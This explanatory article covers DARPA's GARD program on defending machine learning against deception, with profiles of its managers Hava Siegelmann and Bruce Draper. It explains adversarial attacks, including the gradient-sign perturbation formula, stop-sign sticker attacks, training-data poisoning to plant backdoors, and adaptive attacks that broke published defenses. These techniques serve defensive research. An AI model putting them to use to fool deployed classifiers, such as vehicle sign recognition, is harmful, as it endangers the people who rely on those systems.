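# Hava Siegelmann and Bruce Draper, program managers of DARPA's GARD program

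## Deception attacks and the job of a DARPA program manager

Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US agency that funds high-risk research for national security. It paid universities and companies to develop defenses for machine learning systems against inputs built to fool them. Hava Siegelmann, a computer scientist on loan to the agency from UMass Amherst since July 2016, designed the program and announced it in February 2019. Bruce Draper, a computer vision researcher from Colorado State University, took over shortly before the work began and ran it until 2023, and DARPA's funding ended in 2024.

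### How a deception attack works

A deception attack, which most researchers call an adversarial attack, manipulates a machine learning system's inputs or training data to make it behave wrongly. Draper gave the two standard examples in a 2023 podcast interview, the Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems*. A little added noise makes a model label a picture of a panda as a gibbon, and a sticker on a stop sign makes a self-driving car's software mistake the sign for a speed limit sign.

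Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made the panda picture, and their noise was anything but random. Training a model relies on a loss, a number that measures how wrong its answer is, and on a gradient, which gives for every pixel the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. They moved each pixel by the same tiny amount in that direction:

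x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the picture, y its correct label, θ the model's internal settings, J the loss and ε the size of the step. For the panda, ε was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image can record, so a person sees no change.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such small changes matter because their effects add up. Much of a neural network's work is multiplying inputs by weights and summing the results. If a picture has n input values and the weights have an average size of m, then nudging every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by ε·m·n. The total shift grows with the number of pixels, even though the change to each pixel stays invisible. Random noise of the same size does little because its effects on the sum mostly cancel out.

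Attacking a real sign with stickers is harder because the camera's distance and angle keep changing, and a change too faint for the camera to pick up is useless. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) made their changes visible but shaped them to look like graffiti, and searched for a pattern that would work across many photographs taken under different conditions. With black and white stickers on a stop sign, their classifier labeled the sign "Speed Limit 45" in every lab image and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car.

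Later retellings made this result sound more alarming than it was. In *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which announced GARD, DARPA wrote that the trick had fooled machine learning "used by a self-driving car". Eykholt and colleagues had built the classifier themselves, and drove a car toward the sign to simulate an autonomous vehicle. Commercial systems have since proved harder to fool. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published methods for hiding signs, including the one from 2017, on four car models from best-selling brands. Of 30 combinations of sign, method and car, 28 had no effect, though the other two worked reliably. One likely reason for the failures is that these cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it, so the attack has to succeed at every moment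 when detection is possible.

### Where attackers get in, and what they know

The panda and the stop sign are both inference-time attacks, which reach a finished system through the inputs it receives in use. A poisoning attack instead corrupts the system's training data, for example to plant a backdoor that the attacker can exploit later. The stop sign is also a physical attack, because the attacker changes an object instead of a digital file. In its 2019 solicitation for the program, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, DARPA noted that researchers had paid little attention to physical attacks. It considered them of prime importance for real systems, since a defense that guards only the inputs already inside the system cannot stop them.

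Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute the gradient in the formula above. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. A blind attacker cannot query the model and knows little about it.

Blind attacks are possible because altered inputs transfer. Models with different designs, trained on different data, often misclassify the same altered picture, so an attacker can create the picture using their own model and then use it against someone else's. Wang and colleagues attacked the commercial cars this way, although they call their method black-box. Keeping a model secret therefore gives limited protection, as DARPA said in the solicitation.

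### Adversarial training and its limit

When DARPA wrote the solicitation, the most promising defense was adversarial training: training a model on deliberately altered inputs until it learns to classify them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues had already used a simple version on handwritten digits, where it cut the error rate on altered images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its general form:

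min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part of the formula finds the change δ, from a set S of allowed changes, that most raises the loss L on a training image x with label y. The outer part adjusts the model's settings θ to lower the average loss E on these worst cases. In practice, training alternates between the two steps, and the search for δ takes many small moves, whereas the panda attack took one. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs, the resulting model still classified 46% of images correctly under the strongest attack that Mądry and colleagues tried.

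The designer has to choose S, the set of changes the attacker is allowed to make, before training starts. Mądry and colleagues allowed the attacker to change every pixel, but none by more than a fixed amount. A model that does well against every change in S is safe from any attack that stays within S, whatever algorithm the attacker uses, but it has no such guarantee against other attacks.

Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, tested this on a model for handwritten digits whose training had capped the change to any pixel at 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their attack had no such cap and instead kept the total change across the image small, which lets a few pixels change a great deal. They created altered digits using three undefended models, and at the most successful setting 99.8% of these digits fooled the defended model. At a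 gentler setting, which they used to show how little the digits visibly change, 39.9% did. They also tried to train the defense for larger changes. With a cap of 0.3, the model classified 91% of attacked digits correctly. With a cap of 0.4, its accuracy fell to 11% on both clean and altered digits, about the same as random guessing. This failure is less worrying than the first, since per-pixel changes that large are plainly visible.

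DARPA reached much the same verdict in the solicitation. It praised adversarial training as principled, but objected that the method was slow and that attacks using a different metric (a way of measuring the size of a change) could still succeed.

Nine years of work on the method have raised accuracy under attack without removing this limit. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on a public leaderboard reaches 75.28% under attack. As a trade-off, its accuracy on unaltered images is 93.6%, 5.9 points below that of the best undefended model. The leaderboard entry also assumes a per-pixel cap, as Mądry and colleagues did. Models do far worse when attackers may choose among many kinds of change. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths and found worst-case performance below random guessing.

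### Why the field had become pessimistic

Most other defenses were broken before anyone worried about their assumptions. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) targeted nine defenses that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted that year. Each was claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven worked, intentionally or not, by spoiling the gradient that an attacker follows, which hid the model's weakness without removing it.

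Spoiling the gradient gave little protection. Suppose a defense cleans up the image with a step that has no usable gradient, then passes the result to an ordinary classifier. An attacker who follows the gradient gets stuck at the cleaning step. But cleaning barely changes the image, so the attacker can run the whole system forward as usual and, when working backward to find the gradient, pretend that the step does nothing. The estimate is slightly wrong, but over many repetitions it is good enough. Against defenses that added randomness, Athalye and colleagues averaged over many random draws. They completely defeated six of the seven defenses that relied on spoiled gradients and partly defeated the other. The two defenses that did not rely on spoiled gradients were forms of adversarial training, and the model of Mądry and colleagues kept an accuracy of 47%.

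These were adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the defense they had to beat. They exposed an imbalance that Athalye and colleagues described, in which an attacker needs to find only one way through while a defender has to show that there is none. A defense that has survived every known attack may therefore still fail against a new one. In the solicitation, DARPA described an arms race and an "increasingly pessimistic" field, and mentioned theoretical work suggesting that attacks on deep neural networks were inevitable. The agency proposed to look for general defenses that would hold against broad classes of attack.

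### What a program manager does

DARPA has no laboratory of its own, so it pays others to do its research. "We don't do the research in house", Draper told the Open Source Initiative. Roughly one hundred program managers oversee thousands of outside researchers, according to *Serving as a DARPA PM* (Fisher, 2021). Kathleen Fisher had been a program manager in the Information Innovation Office, the part of DARPA that ran GARD, and her account is a useful description of how a program comes about.

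New managers arrive with an idea and refine it by talking to specialists. They must explain without jargon what they want to do, what is wrong with current practice and what "exams" will show whether the program has succeeded. They then have thirty minutes to present the idea to the agency's leaders and another thirty to answer questions. If the leaders approve, the manager writes the solicitation, which sets the terms on which research groups write their own proposals. Fisher compares it to a grant proposal one level up. A panel of government experts helps the manager choose among the proposals. Once the work is under way, the manager visits the teams, reads their reports, moves resources to where they are short and looks for approaches no longer worth pursuing.

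A program manager's understanding of a problem therefore carries unusual weight. It shapes the question DARPA puts to researchers and how their answers are judged, and a group that sees the problem differently has to fit its proposal to the manager's terms or look for money elsewhere. DARPA's *Program Managers*, a recruiting page, traces every success of the agency to a manager's idea. It leaves out the checks on managers. DARPA's leaders can turn a program down, and in GARD a separate government evaluator was to devise the tests.

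The solicitation set GARD's length at 48 months, with a first phase of 12 months and two more of 18 months each. One group of performers, DARPA's term for those it funds, was to work on theory and defenses, and another was to build the testbed for those defenses. No organization could belong to both groups, so that nobody would help build the test for its own defense. All performers were to hold a monthly call with the program manager.

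That manager was unlikely to be the same person throughout. Managers serve limited terms, with an expiration date on their badges, but accounts of the length vary. Draper gave the limit as five years and Fisher as six, while DARPA (2022) gave a range of three to five in its introduction to a podcast episode on the job. In DARPA's current job description, *What is a Program Manager?*, the term is two years with a possible extension to four. Fisher considers the limit useful because it makes managers hurry and keeps them from staying long enough to build an empire.

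The drawback is that programs outlive their founders' terms. Fisher managed only the first half of the four-and-a-half-year program she created on software that resists hacking. Draper's curriculum vitae (2025) lists five programs that he managed at DARPA and marks three of them, including GARD, as inherited. Siegelmann would have had to hand GARD over in any case. The solicitation assumed that the 48-month program would start on December 1, 2019, and so end in late 2023, but even a six-year term would have ended for her in July 2022. She left sooner, after three years according to Federal News Network, and Draper recalled that his predecessor "had to leave DARPA unexpectedly". He thus took over after Siegelmann had published the program's goals and measures but before its performers had begun their work.

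## Siegelmann's vision and the 2019 solicitation

Siegelmann came to DARPA to build machines that learn, and began working on security there later. Her 2016 DARPA staff biography listed her goals as lifelong learning, "context-aware adaptivity" and user-centered applications. She had directed the Biologically Inspired Neural and Dynamical Systems Laboratory at UMass Amherst. She studied neural networks, the brain and genetic networks, and was always interested in how systems adapt.

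She had also founded a theory of "Super-Turing" computation. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, changes its output according to its input. In the slides *Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M)* (2018), Siegelmann explained that a Super-Turing machine also changes its program. An ordinary computer can run a program that rewrites itself, so this ability alone does not take a machine beyond Turing's model, but it describes well what Siegelmann wanted from AI.

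### The frozen machine

Her largest program, Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M), began from the complaint that AI systems stop learning once engineers put them into use. Siegelmann called such systems "frozen". A self-driving car that handles one icy road badly, for example, will handle the next one just as badly. In DARPA's *Toward Machines that Improve with Experience* (2017), which announced L2M, she said the usual remedy was to take the system out of service and retrain it with extra data, and objected that "this approach is just not scalable". Training on the new data alone tends to erase what the system had already learned, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

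DARPA planned L2M as a four-year program with two strands, one to build learning systems and one to look for usable principles in living things. Siegelmann argued that living things had been evolving ways to learn from experience for billions of years, and that machines could almost certainly use some of them. Her slides included a project that imitated the brain's fast learning in the hippocampus and slow learning in the cortex to reduce catastrophic forgetting. Another project copied neuromodulation, the chemical signaling that adjusts how brain cells respond, to divide a network into modules that it could reuse in different contexts.

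In a 2020 radio interview, a Federal News Network host asked Siegelmann whether L2M covered the safety of autonomous vehicles and weapons. She answered that L2M makes systems robust because they keep learning in use, and that GARD was meant to add robustness "even if people come to deceive you".

An icy road and an adversarial attack both present a system with an input for which its training did not prepare it, but only an attacker searches for the system's weakest point. DARPA made this distinction in the GARD solicitation when it put general robustness to noise out of scope. An attacker can reliably produce inputs so improbable under ordinary noise that engineers could otherwise ignore them.

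A system that learns in use is also easier to poison, because it gathers training data in places where an attacker can plant some. Siegelmann was aware of the general danger. Her slides listed "safety and monitoring" among the five core capabilities of an L2M system, and in 2020 the trade publication Novus Light quoted her on how "the very advancements open new avenues by which they can be attacked". GARD was therefore partly a complement to L2M and partly a precaution against the risks that programs like L2M might create.

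Siegelmann gave L2M much more public attention than GARD. She spent most of the radio interview on it and called it "the main piece" of her work at the agency. In March 2019 she gave a DARPA talk titled "Lifelong and Robust Machine Learning", but its abstract, reproduced in *Artificial Intelligence Colloquium* (2019), covers only lifelong learning.

### The immune system as a model

DARPA announced GARD on February 6, 2019, with sweeping statements from Siegelmann. She said of machine learning (ML), "We've rushed ahead, paying little attention to vulnerabilities inherent in ML platforms." That was a fair criticism of organizations deploying machine learning, but less fair to researchers, who by DARPA's own count had proposed dozens of attacks and defenses. She warned of chaos once attack methods "now in their infancy" had matured, and set the absolute goal of making machine learning "safe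 and incapable of being deceived".

The agency's leaders were receptive to the concern. In September 2018 they had announced AI Next, a campaign of more than $2 billion for new and existing AI programs. DARPA's deputy director, Peter Highnam, told a Senate subcommittee that "Adversarial AI" was one of the campaign's areas and that machine learning systems "are easily duped by changes to inputs that would never fool a human" (*Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, 2019).

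Siegelmann modeled the broad defense she wanted on the immune system, which "identifies attacks, wins and remembers the attack" so it can respond better the next time. This idea again applies lifelong learning, now to defense. It also fits her remark to Osborn (2019), in *The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency is pursuing an unprecedented machine-learning “breakthrough”*, that GARD might protect existing machine learning or make "new machine learning".

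The comparison does not fully support the case for general defenses, however. Memory helps against an attack that has already happened, and perhaps against its close relatives, but the attackers who had broken most published defenses did so by designing attacks that were new to those defenses. An organism also usually survives an infection long enough to learn from it, whereas a car that misreads its first altered stop sign may crash before it has learned anything.

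DARPA was more guarded in the solicitation, which appeared six days later and named Siegelmann as its technical contact. It kept the immune system as a possible inspiration, alongside sensory perception and the interactions between bacteria and viruses, but emphasized how several biological mechanisms reinforce each other rather than memory. It also warned that "biological fidelity is not by itself evidence for adversarial robustness." Proposals could borrow freely from biology, but DARPA would judge the results only by how well they defended AI systems.

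Despite the caution, biology was more than an afterthought. Nextgov's *The Pentagon Wants to Stop Enemies From 'Poisoning' AI* (2019) reported on a January notice in which DARPA had already suggested immune systems as an inspiration. The press announcement and the solicitation probably differ partly because DARPA has to explain in an announcement why a problem matters, while in a solicitation it has to give reviewers grounds for rejecting proposals.

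### Whether a complete defense is possible

Siegelmann's aim of machine learning "incapable of being deceived" is hard to reconcile with DARPA's remark in the solicitation that theory "suggests" attacks on deep networks are inevitable. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues had proved a result of this kind in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), using a mostly geometric argument.

In their simplest case, every input is a point on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, and a classifier divides the surface into regions, one for each label. Suppose one class's region covers no more than half of the surface, and an attacker wants to move a point out of it by a step no longer than ε. On an ordinary globe, a short step is enough only for points near the border. On a sphere with very many dimensions, almost the whole surface lies close to any such border, because nearly all of the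 area is near the equator, wherever the equator is drawn. A classical theorem, the isoperimetric inequality, shows that the half sphere is the hardest case for the attacker, so a border of another shape would protect the classifier no better.

For a random member of the class, the probability that the classifier already gets it wrong, or that a step of ε can make it do so, is therefore at least

1 − V · √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

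V is the highest density of the class anywhere on the sphere, relative to an even spread, so it measures how tightly the class is bunched. Suppose n is 1,001 and ε is 0.1, about a sixteenth of the distance from the equator to a pole. The formula then multiplies V by about 0.004. A class spread evenly over half the sphere has a V of 2, and at least 99% of its members are misclassified or open to attack. If V is above about 237, the formula gives no guarantee.

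The formula does not depend on how the classifier works. DARPA wrote of deep networks and welcomed work on other kinds of machine learning, but switching to another kind would not get around this theorem. If anything can, it is a change in V. Shafahi and colleagues extended the result to images, whose pixel values fill a cube instead of a sphere, again on the condition that the data are not too concentrated. They also constructed a class of images for which robustness has no fundamental link to the number of dimensions, and argued that the distribution of the data is the main cause of vulnerability.

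Real photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel patterns, so it was unclear how far such theorems applied to them. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), published three months after the solicitation, introduced a way to estimate the geometric effect from samples of real data. In its experiments, the effect did not fully explain why existing classifiers were weak, and the paper concluded that the impossibility results "should not cause us to lose hope" of more robust ones. DARPA's cautious verb, "suggests", was therefore about right. The theorems had not ruled out much better defenses for real images, but no existing theory guaranteed immunity from deception either.

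### How "general" became a requirement

DARPA made the pursuit of general defenses a condition of funding. It excluded research "solely focused on developing defenses to specific attacks" and asked for defenses that would cover "entire threat scenario classes". A scenario specified the kind of attack, how much the attacker knew, and how much time and computing power each side had. Proposals had to handle such factors in combination. The teams building defenses also had to show where their methods would fail.

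Most earlier work was on labeling still images, often from datasets that DARPA considered too simple. Every GARD defense team would have to handle still images on the scale of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, as well as sound, video or both. Besides labeling, the program was to cover detecting objects, locating them and predicting what comes next. Each phase was to include at least one test in the physical world. The first phase dealt with single sensors, the second with several sensors of one type, such as two cameras, and the third with mixtures such as sound and video.

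DARPA also asked for adaptive defenses in the solicitation. "Current defense methods are fixed," it wrote, echoing the criticism of frozen systems in Siegelmann's earlier program, L2M. A defense that could adjust to variations in an attack would be considerably more robust. DARPA left adaptive defenses for the third phase, along with systems that actively collect more data when an input looks doubtful.

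The requirement was looser than it sounded in several respects. A team could choose to defend against only poisoning or only inference-time attacks. The government would choose the set of attacks at the outset and revise it before each evaluation, and teams would have "ample notice" of the scenarios. The program would add attackers with full knowledge of the model only in the third phase, although researchers had already published defenses that they said could withstand such attackers. One of GARD's three objectives was to find out which defense works best "in a particular situation, given available resources", which would hardly be necessary if a single general defense were enough.

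DARPA called the development of defenses "the heart of the GARD program". In one line of a 2019 table of deliverables, it also asked for a testbed "in a form usable by other organizations", with a library of attacks from the literature and GARD's own defenses.

### What DARPA ruled out

Some of the exclusions covered related problems, such as ordinary cybersecurity or stealing data from a model. Three others affected what GARD could learn about its own subject.

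Military systems and datasets were out of scope. DARPA described GARD as basic research into machine learning under general assumptions, and the program's test scenarios were not to imitate any particular Department of Defense system. This made it easier to work with universities and to publish, but success in the program would not show that a fielded weapon or surveillance system was safe.

Performers could not devise new attacks to advance their research either. GARD would rely "exclusively on published attacks", including any that appeared during its four years, and the testbed team would adapt these to the scenarios. The rule kept a defense program from creating new means of attack, but it also made it hard to test whether a defense was general. A general defense has to hold against attacks that nobody has published yet, and a new defense has no published attack designed to beat it. Athalye,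 Carlini and Wagner had broken most of the nine defenses they examined by tailoring the attack to each one. Their general techniques were public, so the testbed team could use them, but fitting a known technique to an unfamiliar defense takes some of the ingenuity needed to invent an attack. The solicitation did not specify how much a performer could adapt a published attack before it counted as a new one.

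DARPA also refused methods that only detect attacks. It accepted detection as one component of a defense, since a system that detects an attack can, for example, stop taking further input. But detection alone does not give the system the right answer. A car that detects tampering with a stop sign still has to determine what to do at the junction.

### Two measures and their targets

To measure progress, DARPA defined two scores from four accuracies. N is the accuracy of an undefended model that nobody is attacking. P is its accuracy under attack, still without a defense. B is the accuracy under attack with an existing baseline defense, and M is the accuracy under attack with the new one. The scores are the Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) and the Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD):

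DFOM = (M − P) / (N − P)

DIBD = (M − P) / (B − P)

DFOM is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defense recovers, so a perfect defense scores 1. DIBD compares the amount recovered with the amount the baseline recovers, and any score above 1 is an improvement.

Suppose an attack cuts a model's accuracy from 90% to 10%. The baseline defense brings it back to 40% and the new defense to 58%. Of the 80 points lost, the new defense has recovered 48 and the baseline 30. DFOM is 48/80, or 0.6, and DIBD is 48/30, or 1.6. DARPA's targets, which a defense had to exceed, rose with each phase:

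| Setting | Phase 1 (DFOM / DIBD) | Phase 2 (DFOM / DIBD) | Phase 3 (DFOM / DIBD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still images | 0.3 / 1.3 | 0.7 / 2 | 0.95 / 3 |
| Sound and video | 0.3 / 1.3 | 0.7 / 10 | 0.95 / 100 |

For still images, the defense in the example passes Phase 1 but misses both Phase 2 targets, which would require an accuracy above 70%.

Neither score measures the harm a defense does when there is no attack. In the work of Mądry and colleagues on small color photographs, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 95.2% with ordinary training to 87.3% with the defense. DARPA planned to weigh the scores against other measures, including computing requirements, energy use and types of error. It also recognized that scores would vary between samples of inputs, and required the targets to be "in the 90th percentile" of the results. Taken literally, this means that only one sample in ten has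 to reach the target. DARPA may have meant that nine in ten should, which is a much harder test.

A more basic problem with the Phase 3 targets is that even a perfect defense can miss one of them. In the example, a perfect defense would restore accuracy to 90%, for a DFOM of 1, but its DIBD would be 80/30, or 2.67, short of the target of 3. To reach 3, the model would have to be right 100% of the time under attack, ten percentage points more than when it is not attacked.

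This is because DIBD is the DFOM of the new defense divided by the DFOM of the baseline. A perfect defense has a DFOM of 1, so the highest possible DIBD is 1 divided by the share of lost accuracy that the baseline recovers. A score above 3 is possible only if the baseline recovers less than a third of the lost accuracy.

DARPA's example of a baseline was the defense by Mądry and colleagues, which kept 45.8% accuracy under their strongest attack. If that attack reduced an undefended model's accuracy to almost zero, a perfect defense would have a DIBD of about 2.1, barely above the Phase 2 target. GARD's image sets were to be larger and harder, so the baseline would probably recover less accuracy on them and leave more room for improvement. Even with a very good new defense, whether a team reached the target would still depend on how weak the baseline was.

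For sound and video, a defense can reach the final target of 100 only if the baseline recovers less than 1% of the lost accuracy. DARPA had reason to expect weak baselines, since little work on defending either existed, but with a baseline that weak, small changes in its accuracy greatly change the score. The same model has 90% accuracy before the attack and 10% after it. A perfect new defense scores 160 and passes if the baseline defense reaches 10.5%, but scores 80 and fails if the baseline reaches 11%, a difference of five recordings in a test with 1,000.

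## Draper's turn to testing tools and open sharing, 2019 to 2023

Bruce Draper joined DARPA in 2019, when GARD had a solicitation and a table of targets but no research under way. He told the Open Source Initiative that his predecessor, Hava Siegelmann, unexpectedly had to leave just after setting up the program, and that he took over shortly before the work began. Sources disagree on when Siegelmann's term ended. iiab.live's *Hava Siegelmann*, a copy of an older Wikipedia article, gives 2019, but IndraStra's *DARPA Awards Meritorious Public Service Medal to Professor Hava Siegelmann* (2020) still described her as on loan to the agency in June 2020.

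### A specialist in computer vision

Draper came from computer vision, the field in which researchers had found the panda and stop sign attacks. In *Research Background*, he describes his 1993 doctoral thesis on using reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward, to control how a program interprets images. He then worked on unmanned ground vehicles in a DARPA program for three years, and from 1996 to 2019 he co-directed the computer vision lab at Colorado State University.

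Much of the lab's work was evaluating other people's algorithms. Draper says it became "a leader in the statistical evaluation of face recognition algorithms", and it worked closely with a colleague at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. His curriculum vitae lists papers on a software system for evaluating face recognition and on shared challenge problems for the field. Draper was thus familiar with standard data and software for comparing methods long before GARD.

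GARD was one of several programs in Draper's portfolio. DARPA's *The AI tutor* (2021), the page for a podcast episode with him, describes programs on nonverbal communication with computers and on learning from simpler data sets. A new program was meant to guide people through tasks such as fixing the brakes on a military aircraft or making tiramisu. Two others came under "adversarial AI". DARPA summed up the portfolio as work to make AI learn faster, make fewer mistakes, and resist misuse and deception.

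### The December 2021 release

On December 21, 2021, about two years into the program, DARPA opened GARD's testing tools to the public. DARPA (2021) wrote that there were few methods for testing defenses and that the existing ones "lack rigor and sophistication". Developers often believed a defense would work against a range of attacks, then found that a slight variation on one attack broke it. Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research had worked together on the tools.

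The centerpiece was Armory, a software testbed that lets researchers run a defense against known attacks in a defined scenario, then change the scenario and run the test again to see whether the result holds. Because the tests are repeatable, other groups can check the results or try rival defenses under the same conditions.

Armory takes its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a Python library, and also uses ART to connect the model under test. ART predates GARD, which set out to expand it and make it "a definitive standard". ART covers more types of attack than the program does. Besides poisoning and evasion (inference-time attacks), it includes extraction, which copies a model by querying it, and inference, which works out facts about a model's training data. DARPA's solicitation for GARD had excluded the theft of data from a model.

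MITRE supplied data sets and scenarios for Armory. The release also included APRICOT (Adversarial Patches Rearranged In COnText), a data set for studying physical attacks on object detectors, which are programs that find and label objects in a picture. A patch is a printed pattern that an attacker places in the scene to confuse the detector. Without shared data, each team has to make and photograph its own patches, and differences in lighting or camera angle can be mistaken for differences between defenses. DARPA said APRICOT also lets users project things in three dimensions, which makes physical attacks easier to reproduce.

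The fourth piece, Google Research's Self-Study repository, was for training people. It holds "test dummies", defenses that each represent a common idea and that experts already know how to break. Researchers practice by finding the flaw in each one. Draper said the aim was to help people understand "how their ideas really work" and avoid common mistakes.

A team with a new defense for an object detector could therefore connect its model through ART, choose an attack from the library and have Armory run it on MITRE's data. The weakness of a standard test run is that it uses known attacks rather than ones tailored to the defense, like those Athalye and colleagues had designed. Tailoring an attack requires someone to study the defense and work out where it is fragile. The Self-Study repository was the part of the release that taught this skill, so it was more important than its modest description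 suggests.

All of this fit the original plan. Before the 2019 solicitation, MeriTalk reported that GARD had three aims: theoretical foundations, principled defense algorithms and "a scenario-based evaluation framework". Two years later, the director of Draper's office gave almost the same list in a set of slides, *Supply Chain Dilemmas* (Scherlis, 2021). Outsiders had also noticed the testbed. Seven months before the release, *What Clinical Trials Can Teach Us* (2021), which proposed that government act as an "honest broker" in testing AI for cybersecurity, described GARD as a program to create a platform for evaluating attacks and defenses. Draper made the testbed more prominent and changed its intended users. DARPA had called defenses the heart of the program, and it now gave the tools their own public launch.

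### Why cryptography was the model

Draper justified the open release by saying GARD was "taking a page from cryptography". Cryptographers, he said, had "embraced transparency" and found that a technology improves when anyone can try to break it.

Cryptographers publish the design of a cipher and keep only the key secret, so anyone can look for a weakness. People trust a cipher after many capable people have tried for years to break it and failed. Draper made a similar argument about AI, saying that people trust a system when they understand that "a skilled evaluator with the right tools and data" has tested it.

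The comparison suits machine learning partly because inputs altered to fool one model can also fool others, so publishing a defense gives away less than it might seem to. Attackers can download ART too, but DARPA had limited GARD to published attacks, which were already available to them.

The comparison with cryptography works less well as a forecast. Open attack improved cryptography because some designs survived and engineers could build on them. Most defenses for machine learning had not survived, and adversarial training, the main exception, had known limits. Openness could quickly expose bad defenses, which was valuable in a field full of overconfident claims, but it could not ensure that anyone would find a good one.

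### Two interviews in early 2022

Miller (2022) interviewed Draper in January for the Air & Space Forces Magazine article *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*. Draper called techniques for defending trained models "brand new", although Goodfellow and colleagues had published the panda attack and an early defense seven years before. His main concern was the AI that the military buys from commercial suppliers. "How do you vet that—how do you know if it's safe?" he asked. The tools were for developers in the armed forces, the rest of government and the private sector. GARD had excluded military systems from the start, and a related program was to address military needs more specifically.

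Draper described the program more fully in a radio interview with Federal News Network. The interview is undated, but he said GARD had begun about two years earlier and had about two years left, so it probably took place in early 2022. Thirteen performers were then working on three aims. The first was to develop algorithms that known attacks could not fool. The second was to develop theory, "because we're always worried about the unknown attack", and Draper wanted "a theory that defends against all possible effects". The third was to build tools for measuring how vulnerable a system is, which he hoped would become a standard.

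This was close to the 2019 plan, but Draper divided the work differently. DARPA had asked in the solicitation for defenses that themselves covered whole classes of attack. In Draper's summary, the algorithms dealt with known attacks, and protection against unknown ones depended on theory.

He was more ambitious when the host asked about stop signs. He said that "no minor change" should be able to defeat the defenses, whether a sticker, some spattered paint or something cleverer. But "minor" is hard to define. A sticker is minor to a driver, who still sees a stop sign, but it may completely change hundreds of pixels. Researchers need a numerical definition to train a model against such changes or to prove that it resists them, and nobody has one that matches what people consider minor.

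Draper said that MITRE kept a public list of known attacks and that most were "mischief, rather than anything life-threatening". He also explained that ordinary network security would not be enough, because an attacker can fool even a machine learning system that isn't connected to a network by controlling what its sensors pick up. He called this "camouflage for machines". He said earlier academic projects had mostly assumed an attacker who could alter the exact inputs inside the system, and that GARD had extended the work to stickers and poisoned data.

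In May 2022 the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, published *GARD*, which named Draper as project lead and listed the four released tools. It still gave the program's goal as defenses "capable of defeating broad categories of attacks".

### The people who test

The agenda for a June 2022 workshop on how the Air Force tests AI, National Academies' *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems under Operational Conditions* (2022), lists a 45-minute slot for Draper. Other speakers described the problems that he hoped shared tools would solve. In the National Academies' proceedings (2023), Chad Bieber of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office complained that everyone makes their own testing tools, which leaves little room for exchanging them. Jacob Martinez of an Air Force cyber test squadron said that industry paid AI experts more than he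 could offer.

Martinez's point implies both a benefit and a risk for a project like Armory. A squadron that cannot hire specialists gains a great deal from ready-made tests. But Draper's standard for trust included a skilled evaluator, and a squadron without one may run the standard attacks, get a reassuring score and stop testing.

By 2023 Draper was presenting Armory mainly as a tool for test and evaluation staff, whereas DARPA had described it in the 2021 release as a way for researchers to test their defenses. In the podcast with the Open Source Initiative, he said ART was for developers, who need current defenses and standard attacks while they build a system. Armory was for the staff who check a finished system, whether their organization built it or bought it.

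### "Perfect forever"

In the podcast, apparently released on February 9, 2023, according to a Chartable listing, Draper gave his clearest statement about what defenses can achieve. He did not believe any single defense could be "perfect forever". No such "silver bullet" had ever appeared in cyber defense, and he did not expect one in AI. He described a "game of cat and mouse", in which attackers answer each better defense with a better attack.

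This prediction is far from Siegelmann's goal of machine learning "incapable of being deceived". Draper himself may not have changed his mind since the radio interview, where he had described what GARD's researchers were trying to build rather than what would happen to deployed systems over many years. A defense could hold against a broad class of attacks and still eventually fall to one outside that class.

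Draper's practical proposal, however, no longer depended on a general defense. If developers everywhere used ART's interfaces, a whole community would look for a defense against each new attack, and the first good one could spread immediately to every system that used them. He wanted commercial systems to include "the best-known current defenses" and add newer ones as they appeared. Siegelmann had imagined a system that would remember attacks itself, like an immune system, whereas Draper's proposal relied on developers to keep track of attacks and share the defenses they found.

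Software companies already distribute security patches this way, but a machine learning defense is often harder to install. A company can easily add an image-cleaning step to an existing model, but such defenses had proved weak. Adversarial training is stronger, but it changes the model's internal settings, so for a car maker, adopting it is more like releasing a new version of the product than installing a patch. After downloading the code, the company has to retrain its model on altered inputs, accept some loss of accuracy and test the result again.

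### Practice ahead of theory

When the hosts asked about gaps that regulation might address, Draper instead described an academic one. Researchers were getting better at defending systems and evaluating them, he said, but still lacked "a good deep theoretical understanding of what the threats are". He wanted an equivalent of the relation in cryptography between key length and security, which he said the field did not yet have.

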